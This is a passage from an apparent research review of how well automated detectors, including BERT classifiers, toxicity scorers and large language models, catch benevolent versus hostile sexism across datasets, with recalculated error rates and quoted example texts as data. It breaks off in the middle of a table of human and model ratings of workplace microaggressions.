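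Perspective's toxicity scores differed more between collections than between sexist and non-sexist texts. Within Jha and Mamidi's collection, sexist tweets scored higher than non-sexist ones, but they scored lower than even the non-sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's hostile collection. A threshold low enough to flag Jha and Mamidi's sexist tweets would also flag Waseem and Hovy's angry but non-sexist ones. Perspective can help detect aggressively phrased sexism, but it is unreliable for sexism in a neutral or friendly tone.

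The team used a regression to examine the mistakes made by the versions of BERT trained on the omnibus set. It estimated how the chance of a correct answer varied with a text's label, type of sexist content, phrasing, source and level of agreement among annotators. BERT made more mistakes on texts that annotators disagreed about, on sexist tweets from the benevolent collection, and on texts that endorsed inequality.

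This result seems to conflict with that of Jha and Mamidi, whose models detected benevolent sexism more easily than hostile sexism. The new labels are a likely explanation. Most of the tweets collected with Jha and Mamidi's search phrases were now labeled non-sexist, so the phrases alone no longer indicated sexism, and BERT had to distinguish sexist from harmless uses of them. Since BERT's training data included benevolent tweets, a lack of examples can't fully explain its mistakes on them.

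### From general abuse to misogyny in Polish

Gajewska (2026), in *A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media*, trained two models on general abuse and tested them on misogyny, then trained the same models on misogyny, which provides the comparison that transfer studies need. One model was a Polish version of BERT and the other was HerBERT, a similar Polish model. The general abuse came from BAN-PL, a collection of harmful posts from the Polish site Wykop.pl, and the training set had 800 examples.

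The misogyny dataset contains 867 Facebook comments about a media controversy involving the influencer Anna Lewandowska. Two large language models, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, labelled each comment as misogyny, gender stereotyping or neutral, and an expert decided the cases where the models disagreed.

After training on general abuse, BERT scored 0.875 on general abuse but 0.568 on misogyny, a fall of 0.307. When trained on misogyny, it scored 0.753 on misogyny, so transfer accounts for about 0.185 of the fall and the difficulty of the new dataset for the other 0.122. HerBERT fell from 0.830 to 0.507 and scored 0.760 when trained on misogyny, so transfer accounts for 0.253 of its fall.

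Gajewska also tested HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard, two classifiers that other teams had trained on safety data covering several kinds of harmful content. Neither was trained on the misogyny dataset. The published accuracy and F1 scores are detailed enough to work out how many of the 174 test comments each model classified correctly. If the test set has the same proportions as the whole dataset, about 85 of its comments are misogynistic or stereotyping and 89 are neutral.

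| Model | Training data | Macro-F1 | Harmful comments caught (of about 85) | Neutral comments passed (of about 89) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | General abuse | 0.568 | 36 | 65 |
| BERT | Misogyny | 0.753 | 65 | 66 |
| HerBERT | General abuse | 0.507 | 61 | 30 |
| HerBERT | Misogyny | 0.760 | 55 | 78 |
| HerBERT-Guard | Broader safety data | 0.686 | 42 | 80 |
| Bielik-Guard | Broader safety data | 0.632 | 35 | 79 |

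The two models trained on general abuse learned from the same 800 examples but failed in opposite ways. BERT missed more than half of the harmful comments, and training on misogyny fixed this without changing its false alarm rate. HerBERT caught more harmful comments when trained on general abuse than on misogyny, but it also flagged about two-thirds of the neutral ones. So even a large fall in macro-F1 is weak evidence that a detector *misses* sexism, unless the paper reports recall or gives enough detail to calculate it.

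HerBERT-Guard's macro-F1 of 0.686 is well above the scores of the models trained on general abuse, and Gajewska takes this as a sign that broader safety training transfers better. But the table shows that HerBERT-Guard caught only about half of the harmful comments, and its score comes mainly from raising few false alarms. Bielik-Guard caught slightly fewer harmful comments than BERT. Broader training seems to have made the classifiers more cautious about flagging comments, which is useful for moderation, but it didn't clearly make them better at finding misogyny.

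In a further test, each model learned to separate misogyny, stereotyping and neutral comments. F1 on stereotyping was 0.200 for BERT, 0.316 for HerBERT and 0.667 for HerBERT-Guard, so earlier safety training may help a model learn a subtle category from very few examples. However, the dataset has only 44 stereotyping comments, about nine of them in the test set, so changing a couple of predictions would change these scores a lot.

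The other results are also fairly uncertain. HerBERT-Guard and the HerBERT model trained on misogyny differ by only 11 correct answers. The reported training, validation and test sets total 1,041 comments, more than the dataset contains, so some comments must appear in two of them. If the overlap involves the test set, the scores for models trained on misogyny could be too high. The labels are imperfect too. On a sample of 100 comments, an independent expert reading agreed with GPT-5.5 on 79 and with Grok 4.3 on 73.

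The main limitation is that the dataset labels misogyny rather than benevolent sexism. It has 377 comments labelled as misogyny, which the guidelines define by hostility, contempt or deep prejudice. Even the stereotyping comments came from an angry discussion of one woman. The experiment shows that a detector of general abuse can do badly on abuse of women even when the sexism is not friendly.

### Between slurs and civil sexism

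An older study, *Misogyny Detection in Twitter* (Pamungkas, Basile and Patti, 2020), comes closer to comparing overt sexism with subtler kinds. Pamungkas and colleagues trained and tested several models on English datasets that included Waseem and Hovy's sexist tweets and two collections from the Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI) competitions. The AMI organisers had searched for words such as "bitch", monitored the accounts of likely targets of harassment, and downloaded tweets by self-declared misogynists. Pamungkas and colleagues think this method probably left out benevolent misogyny.

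The AMI tweets are therefore largely overt, while most of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection contain no abusive words. The table gives BERT's results on these two sources and on HatEval, a dataset of hate speech against women. F1 is for the sexist or misogynistic class alone, and the AMI figures are for the IberEval collection.

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
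| Waseem and Hovy | Waseem and Hovy | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.761 |
| AMI | Waseem and Hovy | 0.722 | 0.229 | 0.348 |
| AMI | AMI | 0.773 | 0.915 | 0.838 |
| Waseem and Hovy | AMI | 0.864 | 0.201 | 0.327 |
| HatEval | AMI | 0.829 | 0.802 | 0.815 |

The first two rows fit the argument about overt training data. The model trained on AMI found only 23 per cent of the sexist tweets in Waseem and Hovy's collection, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on that collection. Its precision stayed fairly high, so the problem was missed sexism rather than false alarms.

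But transfer in the other direction was just as bad. The model trained on Waseem and Hovy's milder tweets found only 20 per cent of the misogyny in AMI. If the lack of abusive wording were the only difficulty, this model should have done much better, because slurs ought to be easy to detect. It had probably learned about football commentators and a cooking programme, which didn't help with AMI.

Pamungkas and colleagues conclude that misogyny and sexism are different phenomena. They also blame how the datasets were gathered and labelled, and the HatEval result supports this second explanation. HatEval is labelled for hate speech rather than misogyny, but most of its tweets about women came from the AMI collections. Even after the researchers removed tweets that appeared in both training and test sets, the model trained on HatEval did nearly as well on AMI as the model trained on AMI. The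 tweets' common source may have mattered more for transfer than whether the datasets shared a definition.

Results for a single pair of datasets can also mislead. On EVALITA, the other AMI collection, the model trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 0.621, close to the 0.682 of a model trained on EVALITA. Yet the two AMI collections date from the same period and come from similar searches.

### From tweets to memes and videos

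The EXIST 2025 competition offers some counterevidence. Chopard and Rawlings (2025), in *Generalizable BERT-Based Cross-Media Sexism Classification*, trained one BERT model on English tweets and another on Spanish tweets, then applied them to memes and videos without further training. For memes, the models received either the words in the image or a description generated by another AI model, and for videos they received a transcript.

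The F1 for sexist content was 0.765 on tweets, 0.624 to 0.644 on memes and 0.689 on videos. Chopard and Rawlings conclude that a model trained on one medium can work on several. Performance didn't collapse as it did between AMI and Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and a likely reason is that the three EXIST datasets share organisers and a definition of sexism.

Labelling every meme sexist would give an F1 of 0.682, which is higher than the detectors scored. On videos, the detectors did slightly better than labelling everything sexist, which could give at most 0.667 because most of the videos are not sexist. The competition's main measure does not reward labelling everything sexist, and doing so for memes scores −0.40. On that measure, the detectors fell from 0.52 on tweets to between 0.03 and 0.09 on memes and 0.07 on videos. The detectors therefore carried over some ability to recognise sexism,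 but F1 makes that ability look greater than it was.

Chopard and Rawlings report no models trained on memes or videos, so it is unclear how much of the fall in performance comes from transfer. A meme's meaning may depend on its picture, in which case even a model that understood the words perfectly would make mistakes. Because EXIST doesn't label benevolent sexism separately, the results also don't show whether the models transferred better on insults or on condescending praise.

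### What else changes between datasets

Several things change at once in all of these experiments, and any of them could lower the score. The next table lists the main differences.

| Transfer | Genre | Platform | Topic | Language | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets to questionnaire statements (Samory and colleagues) | Different | Different | Different | Same | Similar after relabelling |
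| General abuse to misogyny (Gajewska) | Similar | Different | Different | Same | Different |
| Waseem and Hovy to AMI (Pamungkas and colleagues) | Same | Same | Different | Same | Different |
| Tweets to memes and videos (Chopard and Rawlings) | Different | Different | Possibly different | Same | Same |

Differences in genre and platform can make a detector fail even when the sexism is similar. Grosz and Conde-Cespedes wanted to detect sexism at work and judged existing Twitter data poorly suited to the task. They replaced "Kat" with "she", removed duplicate retweets, deleted or wrote out hashtags, and turned slang such as "u" into standard English. They also added quotations about work from other sources. These changes seem sensible, but the paper doesn't compare detectors trained with and without them, so it can't show how much the Twitter style would have mattered.

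Topic is a particular problem when a model has learned from its training data to treat any mention of women as a sign of sexism. In *Sexism Detection on a Data Diet*, Bandyopadhyay, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) trained BERT on EDOS and the "call me sexist, but" tweets combined, then tested it on three other datasets. It did badly on texts about women from HateCheck, a set of deliberately difficult test cases. These texts all contain the word "woman", which the researchers suspect BERT had learned to associate with sexism. HateCheck also includes misspellings and letters replaced by numbers, which could explain part of the result.

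The same experiments suggest that more data of the same kind would not help much. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues could randomly remove up to half of the training texts, which came from EDOS and these tweets, without significantly reducing performance on the original data. The pattern was similar for two of the other datasets.

Moving a detector to another language can also lower its performance, though the size of the drop varies widely. Pamungkas and colleagues used machine translation and a multilingual BERT to transfer detectors between AMI datasets in different languages. A model trained on English tweets scored 0.731 on Spanish tweets, compared with 0.782 for a BERT model trained on Spanish. The same method scored only 0.378 from English to Italian, compared with 0.854 for a model trained on Italian. The researchers attribute part of this gap to poor translation into Italian. When a detector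 misses benevolent sexism in a second language, the failure may therefore be partly due to translation.

Differences in definition are the hardest to remove because they change what the label means. When Kirk and colleagues pooled seven datasets to train the classifier that helped them choose texts for EDOS, they found that the datasets defined sexism and misogyny inconsistently. They reduced every scheme to a yes-or-no label and reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on held-out texts from the same pool. This gave the datasets a common label format, but whether a text was labelled sexist still depended on the definition used by the project it came from.

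*HatePrototypes* (2025) reviews research on hate speech in general and reports that differences in dataset design and annotation affect generalisation more than the choice of model. It also reports that newer training methods bring inconsistent gains, especially between explicit and implicit hate. A drop in score from one dataset to another is therefore a poor measure of how subtle the second dataset is.

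### Changing only the wording

A better test would keep the platform, language and definition the same and change only the kind of abuse. Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2025), in *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, come close to this for hate speech in general. They divided each of four datasets into explicit and implicit hate, trained models on the explicit part and tested them on the implicit part. BERT produced these results, with F1 for the hateful class alone:

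| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| DynaHate | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.37 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| AbuseEval | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Although BERT was trained on explicit hate, it found nearly all the implicit hate in every dataset, and most of its errors were false positives. These results appear to contradict the claim that detectors miss subtle abuse.

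However, a detector can get high recall by flagging everything. Once the explicit hate is removed from AbuseEval, about 14 per cent of the remaining tweets are hateful, so BERT's precision of 0.14 is what it would get by flagging every tweet. In ElSherief and colleagues' Implicit Hate Corpus, the corresponding share is about 39 per cent, and BERT's precision of 0.37 was no better than guessing. Both calculations assume that the test sets kept the datasets' natural proportions. On DynaHate, about half of the remaining texts are hateful, so BERT's precision of 0.68 was better than guessing.

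Zhao and colleagues take the false alarms as evidence that BERT had learned to rely on surface features. That may be right, but a detector that depended on slurs should have missed implicit hate, not flagged it along with everything else. The false alarms could also come from the training procedure. The team corrected for the shortage of hateful examples twice, by sampling the classes evenly and by giving errors on the rarer class more weight. If they also trained BERT this way, the double correction could have made it flag too much.

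Their second experiment controls the content more tightly. They asked GPT-4 to rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets without the slurs and open hostility, while keeping the meaning and the target. People checked the rewrites and kept 375. Models trained only on explicit hate then classified these tweets. HateBERT, a version of BERT with extra pretraining on abusive text, had a macro-F1 of 0.56. Differences in topic, platform or definition are unlikely to explain such a low score, because the rewritten tweets differ from real explicit ones mainly in wording. But GPT-4's own writing style could also have contributed to the errors.

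Zhao and colleagues' own model, also trained only on explicit hate, scored 0.76 on the same tweets. It separates its internal representation of a text into parts meant to capture the writer's motive, the target, the style and the context. Training switches the style part from explicit to implicit and penalises the model if its prediction changes. A model can therefore learn more about implicit hate from overt examples than it does through ordinary training.

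This probably wouldn't extend to benevolent sexism. A slur rewritten as an insinuation still expresses contempt, which the model learns to detect. A sincere belief that women need protecting involves no contempt, so ignoring style wouldn't be enough to catch it.

The most direct experiment would train a detector on hostile sexism alone and test it on benevolent sexism. A brief search found no published study that does this, though one may exist. Researchers could already try it on a small scale. Samory and colleagues confirmed 278 of the hostile tweets and 183 of the benevolent ones as sexist, and judged another 495 tweets from the benevolent collection harmless. Researchers could train one detector on the hostile tweets and another on benevolent tweets, then compare how well each separates the 183 from the 495. Since the hostile and benevolent tweets came from different searches, the test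 would also need some politely hostile tweets found with the benevolent search phrases. If the detector trained on hostile tweets caught those but missed the benevolent ones, a change of topic would be unlikely to explain the misses.

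## Error rates by type of sexism

A simpler way to compare overt and subtle sexism is to use a single dataset. If a detector misses more subtle than overt sexism in texts from the same platform, labeled by the same annotators, a change of genre or definition can't be the reason. Each sexist text in the test set needs a label for its type, but the detector still only has to choose between "sexist" and "not sexist".

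Researchers sort the sexist test texts by type and work out the detector's recall on each. Overall recall is the average of these figures, weighted by how common each type is:

overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Here *w* is a type's share of the sexist texts and *r* is the recall on that type. Backhanded compliments are so rare in EDOS that they barely affect the overall figure.

Improvements are also hard to interpret without a breakdown. *MISO-BR* (2026) introduces a collection of misogynistic texts in Brazilian Portuguese, many of them ironic or based on stereotypes. Models based on individual words found at most 54 of the 90 misogynistic test texts, while BERTimbau, a Brazilian version of BERT, found 74 with fewer false alarms. The extra 20 may well be the implicit ones, but confirming this would require checking the errors text by text, as the paper acknowledges.

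Detectors with similar overall scores can fail on different texts. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared fine-tuned Arabic models with GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, on YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects. The macro-F1 scores were fairly close, but the fine-tuned models missed implicit sexism, benevolent sexism and rules about how women should behave, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged religious advice on modesty and neutral debate about gender roles. Bazaid and Zubiaga had collected the fine-tuned models' training comments from videos chosen by topic, such as marriage or work, rather than by searching for slurs. So this way of collecting data doesn't guarantee that a detector will learn to recognise subtle sexism.

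### The comments that every EDOS system missed

Kirk and colleagues found that the ten best systems in their EDOS competition all misclassified the same 162 of the 4,000 test comments. These were 62 harmless comments that the systems flagged and 100 sexist comments that they missed. The published breakdown of the misses covers the four broad categories but not the eleven narrower ones, so there is no miss rate for backhanded compliments. The rates in the last column are the misses divided by the size of each category.

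| Category | Sexist test comments | Missed by all ten systems | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 89 | 9 | 10% |
| Derogation | 454 | 34 | 7% |
| Animosity | 333 | 41 | 12% |
| Prejudiced discussion | 94 | 16 | 17% |
| All | 970 | 100 | 10% |

The systems missed a larger share of prejudiced discussion than of any other type of sexism, and they missed threats at about the same rate as sexist comments overall. Kirk and colleagues point out that animosity accounts for the most misses and threats for the fewest, which they expected because threats are usually explicit. But there are also far fewer threats to miss.

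*Adaptable Moral Stances of Large Language Models on Sexist Content* (2024) treats animosity and prejudiced discussion as the potentially implicit part of EDOS. Under that division, all ten systems missed 13 per cent of the implicit comments and 8 per cent of the others. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large with so many comments. The true gap is probably larger, because 182 of the 427 "implicit" comments are casual uses of gendered slurs, which should be easier to detect. If the systems caught all 182, they missed 23 per cent of the rest.

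A shortage of training examples doesn't obviously explain the pattern. The training set has 310 threats and 333 examples of prejudiced discussion, yet the miss rates were 10 and 17 per cent. (The difference between these two categories could be chance, since it rests on 25 missed comments.)

The table also leaves out many misses, because it includes a comment only if all ten systems got it wrong. The winning system had a macro-F1 of 0.8746. If it produced as many false positives as false negatives, it missed about 184 of the sexist comments, or 19 per cent. The comments that only some systems missed could be spread across the categories differently from those in the table.

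Two of the researchers read 100 of the 162 comments and decided that the label was wrong and the systems were right in 24 cases. Of the 76 real errors, 52 were missed sexism. One recurring kind sounded positive, including backhanded compliments such as "STEM ain't hard, wamans can do it too!" Others were stereotypes inside jokes, irony, slang, and rarer insults such as "hag". The systems also missed some explicit comments, including a question about how to choke a woman. Kirk and colleagues give no counts for these groups, so it is unclear how much benevolent sexism the best systems missed.

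Khan and colleagues found that one model made most of its mistakes on the EDOS training data with a predicted probability above 0.9. A platform can send uncertain cases to a human moderator, but that doesn't catch a sexist comment that the detector confidently labels harmless.

### Naming the type of sexism is a different task

The best scores in the EDOS competition were 0.8746 for classifying comments as sexist or not sexist and 0.5606 for sorting sexist comments into eleven categories. The second score can't show that detectors miss subtler forms of sexism, because the eleven-category test contains only sexist comments and doesn't include "not sexist" as a possible answer.

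Suppose a system classifies "Women are delicate flowers who need to be cherished" under stereotypes when the correct category is backhanded compliments. The eleven-category task counts this as an error, but a detector that flagged the comment as sexist would be right. A system might also choose the correct category for a comment already identified as sexist, yet fail to flag the same comment when it has to detect the sexism first.

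The two scores aren't on comparable scales either. A program that always chose the most common category would score 0.43 on the binary task and 0.03 on the eleven-category one. The eleven-category score also gives every category equal weight, so the 14 condescending explanations count as much as the 205 descriptive attacks.

Results from a newer system show how much this weighting matters. In *When in Doubt, Consult*, Alajmi and Pergola (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on sexism data and passed its uncertain cases to larger models. The larger models judged each comment from several assigned viewpoints, such as a linguist's and a psychologist's, and another model then made the final decision. This raised the binary score from 0.90 to 0.92 and the eleven-category score from 0.42 to 0.59.

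About five-sixths of the eleven-category gain came from two categories with 32 comments between them. F1 rose from 0.23 to 0.97 on the 18 backhanded compliments and from 0.10 to 0.93 on the 14 condescending explanations, while scores for both kinds of prejudiced discussion fell. The 0.97 means that the system identified all 18 compliments and wrongly put one other comment in the category, which is surprisingly good given that the three original annotators never all agreed on these comments. This suggests that language models can recognise a backhanded compliment when they have to choose among kinds of sexism. Alajmi and Pergola don't break the binary result down by type, so it is unclear whether their detector misses fewer backhanded compliments.

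In the video dataset from *Beyond Binary Classification*, models did worst on objectification, so the hardest category to identify isn't always the subtlest. Most models scored below 0.30 on objectification in one part of the data, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using both words and images, scored 0.82 on discrimination. Objectification in a video may depend on the images, which a text-only model doesn't process.

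### Hostile and mild wording in BeyondGender

*BeyondGender* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) labels the tone of sexist texts directly. Its dataset has about 21,000 English and Chinese texts, mostly YouTube comments, with the rest from EDOS and a Chinese dataset. Annotators first decided whether a text was sexist. If it was, they recorded which gender it targeted, whether its phrasing was hostile, and whether it expressed misogyny or misandry (hatred of, contempt for or prejudice against women or men).

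A text counts as "hostile" here if it is aggressive or threatening, or if it uses derogatory gendered terms, so the label describes wording rather than attitude. All other sexist texts count as "benevolent or mild", whether they praise women or state a stereotype neutrally. The English data has 5,312 hostile texts and 742 benevolent or mild ones, while the Chinese data has 713 hostile and 978 benevolent or mild.

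Luo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and two related models, and prompted several large language models with instructions and examples. The table shows how often four of the models missed misogyny, and how often they mislabeled other sexist texts, such as attacks on men, as misogyny.

| Language | Model | Hostile misogyny missed | Mild misogyny missed | Other hostile texts called misogyny | Other mild texts called misogyny |
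|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | BERT | 31% | 47% | 26% | 20% |
| Chinese | RoBERTa | 20% | 32% | 51% | 38% |
| Chinese | DeBERTa | 29% | 47% | 35% | 23% |
| Chinese | ChatGPT | 7% | 20% | 75% | 64% |
| English | BERT | 5% | 5% | 85% | 85% |
| English | RoBERTa | 5% | 9% | 74% | 74% |
| English | DeBERTa | 2% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| English | ChatGPT | 4% | 9% | 70% | 76% |

In Chinese texts, BERT missed 31 per cent of hostile misogyny and 47 per cent of mild misogyny, while ChatGPT missed 7 and 20 per cent respectively. All the other models tested also missed mild misogyny more often. But every model classified the same texts, so an unusual batch of mild texts would have affected them all.

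The last two columns help explain the Chinese result. ChatGPT labelled 93 per cent of hostile misogynistic texts and 80 per cent of mild ones as "misogyny". It also gave that label to 75 per cent of hostile texts and 64 per cent of mild texts that were sexist but not misogynistic. Mild texts were therefore 11 to 13 percentage points less likely to get the label, whether or not it was correct, as one would expect if the model treated an aggressive tone as evidence of misogyny. The fine-tuned models show the same pattern, although for BERT the difference on non-misogynistic texts was only 6 points.

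The English results are much weaker evidence because the test set has so few examples of mild misogyny. The published proportions imply that it contains only about 22, while the Chinese test set probably has between 50 and 100. ChatGPT missed 4 per cent of hostile misogyny and 9 per cent of mild misogyny in English, which is about two mild texts. BERT missed 5 per cent of each, or about one mild text.

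In English, BERT labelled nearly every text misogynistic, including 85 per cent of the sexist texts that were not, so its equal miss rates don't show that it could recognise mild misogyny. The training data made this more likely, because about 80 per cent of the English sexist texts are misogynistic. The pattern was strongest in DeBERTa, which missed almost no misogynistic texts but also labelled almost all the others misogynistic.

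These figures are weak evidence about benevolent sexism in particular, because the mild group mixes compliments with calmly stated contempt, and a model might catch one and miss the other. Some compliments may not be counted in the miss rates. Only a quarter of the mild sexist texts in the English test set count as misogynistic, and annotators could reasonably have called praise for women's gentleness sexist without calling it hatred, contempt or prejudice. Miss rates for the broader "sexist" label would be more useful, but Luo and colleagues break down by tone only the errors on misogyny and misandry.

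Luo and colleagues trained and tested the fine-tuned misogyny classifiers only on sexist texts, so when a classifier missed misogyny, it labeled the text as another kind of sexism rather than as harmless. The models are also old, and the error rates of the 2023 version of ChatGPT are a poor guide to current language models.

### When hostile sexism is polite too

BeyondGender compares aggressive wording with mild wording, regardless of the attitude expressed. British parliamentary debates make it easier to compare different attitudes expressed in similarly mild wording, because members of parliament usually avoid slurs even when they are hostile. For example, one speaker in 1905 opposed women in municipal government, arguing that they went into too much detail.

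In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, two researchers read 300 speeches and found hostile sexism in 28 and benevolent sexism in 54, with 16 speeches containing both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 14 speeches as hostile and 32 as benevolent. Its recall was between 0.43 and 0.46, so it missed more than half of the sexist speeches, but recall was similar for both kinds. If benevolent sexism were much harder to recognise than hostile sexism in equally formal language, recall should have been clearly lower for benevolent sexism.

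This result suggests that a lack of abusive wording matters more than praise. But the benevolent speeches may not have sounded very warm. A sentiment classifier rated 77 per cent of the benevolent speeches in the wider collection as negative, compared with 87 per cent of the hostile ones. Most were arguments about a political dispute, and a short compliment on social media could be harder to recognise as sexist.

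Other models did show a gap. The researchers measured each model's agreement with the human labels using kappa:

| Model | Hostile sexism | Benevolent sexism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.42 | 0.38 |

All four models agreed less with people about benevolent sexism than about hostile sexism, but only DeepSeek V3 did so by a wide margin. The two researchers also had low agreement with each other before discussing their disagreements, with a kappa of 0.30 for hostile sexism and 0.27 for benevolent sexism. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore be cases that careful readers could decide either way.

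### Angry texts that are not sexist

A model that relies on tone is likely to miss sexism that sounds mild and to flag angry texts that aren't sexist. The second error is a useful check for reliance on tone because a shortage of training examples of benevolent sexism wouldn't directly cause it.

The EDOS systems made both kinds of error. Among the harmless comments that all ten flagged as sexist, Kirk and colleagues found matter-of-fact descriptions of men's groups, criticism of individual women, and counter-speech (replies that oppose sexism). In one of these comments, the writer was angry on women's behalf and complained, with a good deal of swearing, that women have to entertain men to avoid being attacked.

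The errors that all ten EDOS systems shared included more misses than false alarms. In HatEval, an earlier competition on hate speech against women and immigrants, 89 per cent of the errors by the top three systems were false alarms. Kirk and colleagues attribute the difference to the subtler and more varied sexism in EDOS. That seems plausible, but the two results measure different things, since the EDOS result covers only errors that all ten systems made.

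Luo and colleagues report that models in both Chinese and English tend to mistake hostile wording for misogyny or misandry. Their misogyny figures support this for Chinese, where RoBERTa wrongly labelled 51 per cent of hostile texts and 38 per cent of mild ones as misogynistic. The English misogyny results are inconsistent, and ChatGPT made the mistake slightly more often on mild texts.

Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, studied counter-speech in tweets about women in the UK parliament, posted around political controversies in 2022. One controversy was over a newspaper report alleging that Angela Rayner, then deputy leader of the Labour Party, had tried to distract the prime minister by crossing and uncrossing her legs. Many people condemned the report, often using the same vocabulary as those who mocked her. Annotators labelled 1,343 tweets as sexist, anti-sexist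 or neither, and five language models sorted them into the same categories.

All five models did poorly. Mistral 7B had the best macro-F1, at 0.54. Its accuracy was 82 per cent, presumably because most tweets were "neither". The models labelled too many tweets as sexist and often failed to recognise anti-sexist ones, so a platform that used them to remove sexism could also silence people who object to it.

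The labels make these results hard to interpret precisely. One person labelled each of the first 833 tweets, and three people labelled each of the other 510. When the three split two to one, Dutta and Banducci used the dissenting annotator's label to preserve minority views, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the other two. The models were also small, with at most about eight billion parameters, and current models may do better.

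Besides tone, the topic or quoted words may lead a model to confuse anti-sexist speech with sexism. Both usually mention women and discrimination, and a reply may repeat the remark it criticises. The questionnaire statements that Samory and colleagues collected could help separate these explanations, because some of them calmly reject sexist beliefs. A model that relied on an angry tone should classify those statements as harmless, while one that relied on the topic of women's equality would flag them.

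## Toxicity scorers and large language models

Most of the detectors described so far learned from texts that people had labelled as sexist or not sexist, so gaps in those datasets could explain their failures. Platforms can also use systems that weren't trained on a sexism dataset. Toxicity scorers rate how hostile a comment is likely to seem, and large language models can classify a text by following written instructions. If these systems also miss benevolent sexism, gaps in sexism datasets can't be the only cause.

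### What a toxicity scorer predicts

Perspective is a Google toxicity scorer that Kirk and colleagues used to help choose comments for EDOS. According to the vendor directory entry *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, it scores the impact people may perceive a comment to have on a conversation. It can rate a comment for toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. These are all forms of hostility or rudeness, and none covers a flattering stereotype.

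A scorer of this kind learns from comments that people have rated. Suppose ten people read two comments. One person calls "Women bring a gentleness to this office that men never could" toxic, and eight say the same of "Whoever broke the printer is a fucking idiot." A scorer that predicted these reactions perfectly would give the first comment 0.1 and the second 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag only the second. More ratings or a stronger model wouldn't help, because the scorer has already predicted correctly that most readers won't object to the stereotype.

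Readers' reactions are a particularly poor guide to benevolent sexism, because Barreto and Ellemers found that people like benevolent sexists more than hostile ones. A scorer would probably do somewhat better on "Men are better leaders than women", which is polite but likely to annoy people. In Samory and colleagues' tests, Perspective was worse at finding sexism than a rule that flagged any gendered word.

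Perspective may also have influenced what language models learn. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have used it to measure the toxicity of their models' output and to reduce harmful training data, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). A filter like this would remove much hostile sexism but leave most benevolent sexism. A model trained on the filtered text could still learn many benevolent stereotypes, but might not learn that they are sexist.

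Perspective's developers will close the service on 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to another one, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A large language model is one possible replacement.

### Asking a language model to judge

A large language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions. To use it as a detector, a researcher writes a prompt containing a definition of sexism, the text to classify and the permitted answers. The model generates an answer, and a program records it as a label. Researchers call this method zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled examples. The model's weights don't change, so the definition has to convey what a model would ordinarily learn from thousands of labelled examples.

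*Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, to classify each speech, with up to five speeches before it and five after it as context. One prompt asked whether the speech concerned women's political rights. If it did, a second prompt defined hostile and benevolent sexism and asked for a yes or no on each. For every "yes", the model had to name a subtype and quote a sentence or phrase as evidence. Researchers can use the quotation to check the answer, but requiring it may also make the model less likely to flag sexism that builds up gradually over a speech.

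The method depends on the model already knowing a good deal about sexism and how to follow instructions, and small models may not know enough. In *Large Language Models with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Approach*, Riahi Samani, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested two small models on EDOS before and after training them on the dataset. The final stage of training taught the models to prefer the correct label over an incorrect one. The table shows macro-F1 for classifying comments as sexist or not sexist.

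| Model | Zero-shot | After training on labels | After preference training as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Tossing a coin would score about 0.46 on this test set, so the zero-shot models did little better than chance. Riahi Samani and colleagues conclude that language models need training on the task to be useful for detecting sexism.

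Their procedure makes that conclusion less secure. The models replied in ordinary prose, and the researchers trained a logistic regression classifier to convert the replies into labels, apparently in the zero-shot tests too. About three-quarters of EDOS comments are not sexist, so if the replies were vague, the classifier would mostly have labelled them "not sexist", even when the model had recognised sexism. Both models are also small and old. Larger ones do much better on the Spanish videos described below, where LLaMA-3-8B classified 62 per cent of one set correctly and LLaMA-3-70B, which has about nine times as many parameters, classified 83 per cent correctly.

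### Subtle sexism at work

In *Are Compliments Bad Now?*, Lagos Rojas, Genç and colleagues (2026) compared larger models with people on gender microaggressions, which they define as subtle and often ambiguous discrimination that people tend to dismiss as minor. They started with 401 work-related posts from a website where people report microaggressions, narrowed them down to 60 suitable ones, and rewrote eight of those as dialogues of two or three lines. They also wrote two ordinary exchanges about shared files as controls.

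The researchers recruited 47 men, 47 women and 47 non-binary people, all with at least a year's work experience. They excluded six participants who had apparently used AI to write their answers, leaving 135. The seven models were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Each model judged every dialogue ten times.

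People and models received the same definition and were both asked whether the dialogue contained a gender-based microaggression. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The table gives the average ratings.

| Dialogue | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| A man introduces a woman as his best female mechanic and calls her too easily offended when she objects | 4.56 | 4.94 |
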